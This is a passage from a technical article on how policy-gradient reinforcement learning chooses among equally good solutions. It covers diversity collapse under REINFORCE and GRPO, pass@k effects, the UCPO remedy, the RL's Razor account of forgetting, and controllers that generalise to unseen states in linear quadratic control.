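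By their analysis, errors by the checking program don't change the winner either, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, the wrong ones take over. In their equation, as with the two-action loss, learning nearly stops when almost all the probability is on wrong answers.

### Does sampling noise pick a winner?

Sampling can break a tie that the exact gradient would preserve. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a one-state problem with one bad action and any number of equally good ones. They state that with a small enough step size, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO converge with probability 1 to a policy that always picks the same good action. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning doesn't restore variety that a model has lost.

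The proof has a gap that matters for REINFORCE. Suppose no bad action is left, and two good actions have probabilities p and 1 − p. The algorithm samples the first with probability p, which raises log(p/(1 − p)) by 2η(1 − p), and the second with probability 1 − p, which lowers it by 2ηp, so the average change is zero.

This is a fair game with bounded steps, so it can't go to infinity in one direction. It can't settle at a finite value either, because the steps don't shrink to zero there. The lead would therefore have to change repeatedly, at longer and longer intervals. The proof requires the expected odds of the trailing actions to fall at every step, but in a fair game they rise. For example, from an even split with η = 0.1, the odds average 1.005 after one step, up from 1.

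At a typical moment late in training, one action would still have nearly all the probability, which is what collapse means in practice. But the argument doesn't show that the same action stays dominant permanently under REINFORCE. That conclusion is more plausible for GRPO, which makes no update when every sample in a group is correct. Its remaining updates favor the leading action on average, so the policy drifts steadily toward that action in addition to fluctuating randomly.

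Dang and colleagues also considered REINFORCE with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If this version converges, the probabilities of the good actions keep their starting ratios to one another, as they do under natural policy gradient. The penalty prevents the collapse but doesn't add variety that the starting policy lacked.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, watched the collapse in an experiment small enough to track every probability. Their policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. They tried three starting ratios among the correct outputs, with five random seeds for each:

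| Starting ratio | Winner in the five runs | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The first output every time | 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The first output every time | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | First in three runs, second in one, third in one | Not given, but every run collapsed |

An entropy of 16% corresponds to roughly a 96–4 split between two outputs, and 32% to roughly 89–11. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the narrowing did not show up in the reward.

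The middle row started at 99% of the maximum entropy, and a lead that small would grow very slowly under the exact gradient once most of the probability was on correct outputs. GRPO's normalization and sampling noise both speed up that growth.

Lochab and colleagues describe the collapse as accelerating, but their formula predicts that it slows down on problems the model has mastered. In the formula, the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to A⁺(π₁ − π₂), where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer. A wider gap between π₁ and π₂ means faster growth, but A⁺ equals the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the group, which falls towards zero as the model improves.

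### What this means for real language models

Researchers usually look for lost variety using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, where ρ is the probability that one sample is correct, so it doesn't depend on how ρ is divided among the correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct solution to a problem therefore has a perfect pass@k on that problem, and the theorems about ties don't by themselves predict a drop in pass@k.

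A model's average pass@k over a set of problems can fall even when its average pass@1 does not. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass@4 is 94%. If it always solves one and never the other, its average pass@1 is still 50%, but its average pass@4 falls to 50%. Dang and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. With longer training, its success rates on test problems moved towards 0 or 1, and pass@k for larger k fell while pass@1 improved.

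That training was supervised, meaning the model imitated given answers. Dang and colleagues connect it to the growth of the weights in separable classification. They trained a linear classifier on two overlapping clusters in 1,000 dimensions and sampled its predictions on 400 test inputs. As the weights grew, the probability of the correct label moved towards 0 or 1 on each input, and pass@k fell while pass@1 rose. The same overconfidence makes validation loss rise. When they continued training a small language model with reinforcement learning, pass@k for larger k could also fall.

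Lochab and colleagues tested a remedy for the reinforcement learning stage. Their method, UCPO, adds a penalty to GRPO that is smallest when all correct answers are equally likely, which shifts reinforcement from common correct answers to rare ones. They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five test sets:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
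|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points on average. The smallest model's pass@1 fell by two points. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues highlight is ten points, for the second model on the 2024 AIME competition, which amounts to three more problems out of 30.

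These results suggest that favoring the leading answer during training makes the model lose some coverage of new problems. They don't show that ties among correct answers cause most of the lost coverage, because the penalty could also help by slowing the growth of the model's confidence in general.

An ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards variety among all answers, left the first model's average pass@64 almost unchanged at 75.0%. Lochab and colleagues saw why in the 20-output experiment, where the bonus also made wrong outputs more likely. The stronger the bonus, the lower the probability of a correct output.

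### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that policy gradient, without any penalty, picks the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. This seems to contradict the results above. From (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), that policy would be (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is the limit of natural policy gradient, but the exact calculation for ordinary policy gradient gives (1, 0, 0).

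Their evidence comes from a study of forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning on given answers or GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated this with different settings to produce dozens of models, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and benchmarks of old abilities.

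With reinforcement learning, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference between the two methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that predicts forgetting, using a small network that they could train to convergence. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so many policies were equally good.

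The KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Two further comparisons support the view that forgetting depends on where the training answers come from. On the science questions, a model trained with REINFORCE on only its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. SimPO, which uses correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So learning from incorrect answers doesn't explain the difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning.

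In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the models represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both methods reached similar accuracy on the new task.

### Why the theorem and the calculation disagree

The theorem in *RL's Razor* divides each round of policy gradient into two steps. The first discards the wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the correct ones, which gives the optimal policy closest to the current one. The second fits the policy to this target. The theorem assumes that every round completes the second step. If the policy starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the target is (0.75, 0.25, 0). A full fit reaches this target in one round, and later rounds leave the policy unchanged.

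Ordinary policy gradient takes only one small step towards the target before the target changes. A step of size 1 adds 0.12 to the first action's score and 0.04 to the second's, because the first action's probability is further below its target. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to 3.25. If training continued towards the original target, later steps would bring the ratio back to 3. But the next round computes a new target from the new policy, about (0.765, 0.235, 0), and the round after that starts from a still larger ratio.

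The theorem also has a version for imperfect fits, which requires the errors to have a finite sum. In the three-action example, the error in each round is roughly π₃, the probability still on the wrong action. This shrinks like 1/t, so the sum of the errors is infinite.

Shenfeld and colleagues warn that the limit may not hold exactly for neural networks, because the set of policies a network can represent lacks the geometry the proof requires. The example shows that the limit can fail even for a plain softmax with one score per action, where that geometry isn't the cause.

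One of the paper's experiments agrees better with the calculation than with the theorem. For the digit task, the paper computes the closest policy that is always correct and uses it to label the data for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had already reached the closest policy, fine-tuning on these labels should have reduced forgetting little, if at all, by comparison.

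The disagreement is about the limit, and fine-tuning stops long before that. At t = 100 in the three-action example, the KL divergence from the starting policy to the trained one is 0.67. A policy with the same error rate that had kept the starting ratio would have a divergence of 0.54. If supervised training on labels that always used the second action had reached the same error rate, with the first action's probability down to 1%, the divergence would be 2.85.

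So policy gradient can stay much closer to its starting point than training on someone else's answers does, even though it doesn't find the closest solution. The forgetting experiments support only this weaker claim. Shenfeld and colleagues tested moderate-sized models and say the behavior of the largest ones is unknown.

### Controllers and unseen starting states

In problems with continuous states, the choice between equally good solutions can decide what happens in situations that never came up in training. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a system whose state is a vector x. At each step the next state is

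Ax + Bu,

where the matrices A and B describe the system and u is the control. The controller sets u = Kx, and training adjusts the matrix K, starting from zero, by gradient descent on the total squared length of the states over H steps. The control itself costs nothing and can move the state in any direction, so the best response to any state is to send it straight to zero.

Training uses too few starting states to span the whole space. Any K that sends those states to zero minimizes the training cost, whatever it does to other states. Razin and colleagues asked how the learned controller handles starting states perpendicular to those used in training.

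If the system never leaves the directions it started in, K stays at zero in all the others, because every gradient is computed from the states the system visits during training. This happens, for example, when A and B are both the identity matrix, so that an uncontrolled state stays where it is.

A system that moves between states on its own gives a very different result. Suppose the state has two coordinates, A swaps them at every step, B is the identity, and training always starts from (1, 0). Before the controller has learned anything, the system alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first gradient contains information about both. With the step size that Razin and colleagues use, one gradient step solves the training problem.

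In a run of H = 18 steps, the same gradient step also makes the controller cancel 90% of the motion from (0, 1), a starting state it never trained on, so the next state is (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0). With H = 2, it cancels only half. In D dimensions, with A moving the state through the coordinates in turn, the error on unseen starting states is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times that of an optimal controller that ignores those states, so it tends to zero as the runs get longer.

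The controller that ignores unseen states also has the smallest norm of all the controllers that solve the training problem. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm solution in least squares, but policy gradient doesn't find it here. With H = 18, the learned K has a squared norm of 1.81, while the smallest possible is 1. This happens because a controller's gradients contain the later states of each run as well as the starting states, and the later states can point in directions that the starting states don't cover.

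The controller never acts at random, so exploration comes from the system's own motion. Razin and colleagues also proved that for a typical random system, the first gradient step reduces the error on unseen starting states on average. But the proof requires a very small step size. With five dimensions and runs of five time steps, the guaranteed reduction is at most about two parts in a hundred billion.

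Their experiments suggest that the effect is much larger than this guarantee and also occurs in non-linear systems with neural network controllers. They propose deliberately choosing the starting states for training so that the system passes through more of the situations the controller will later face.
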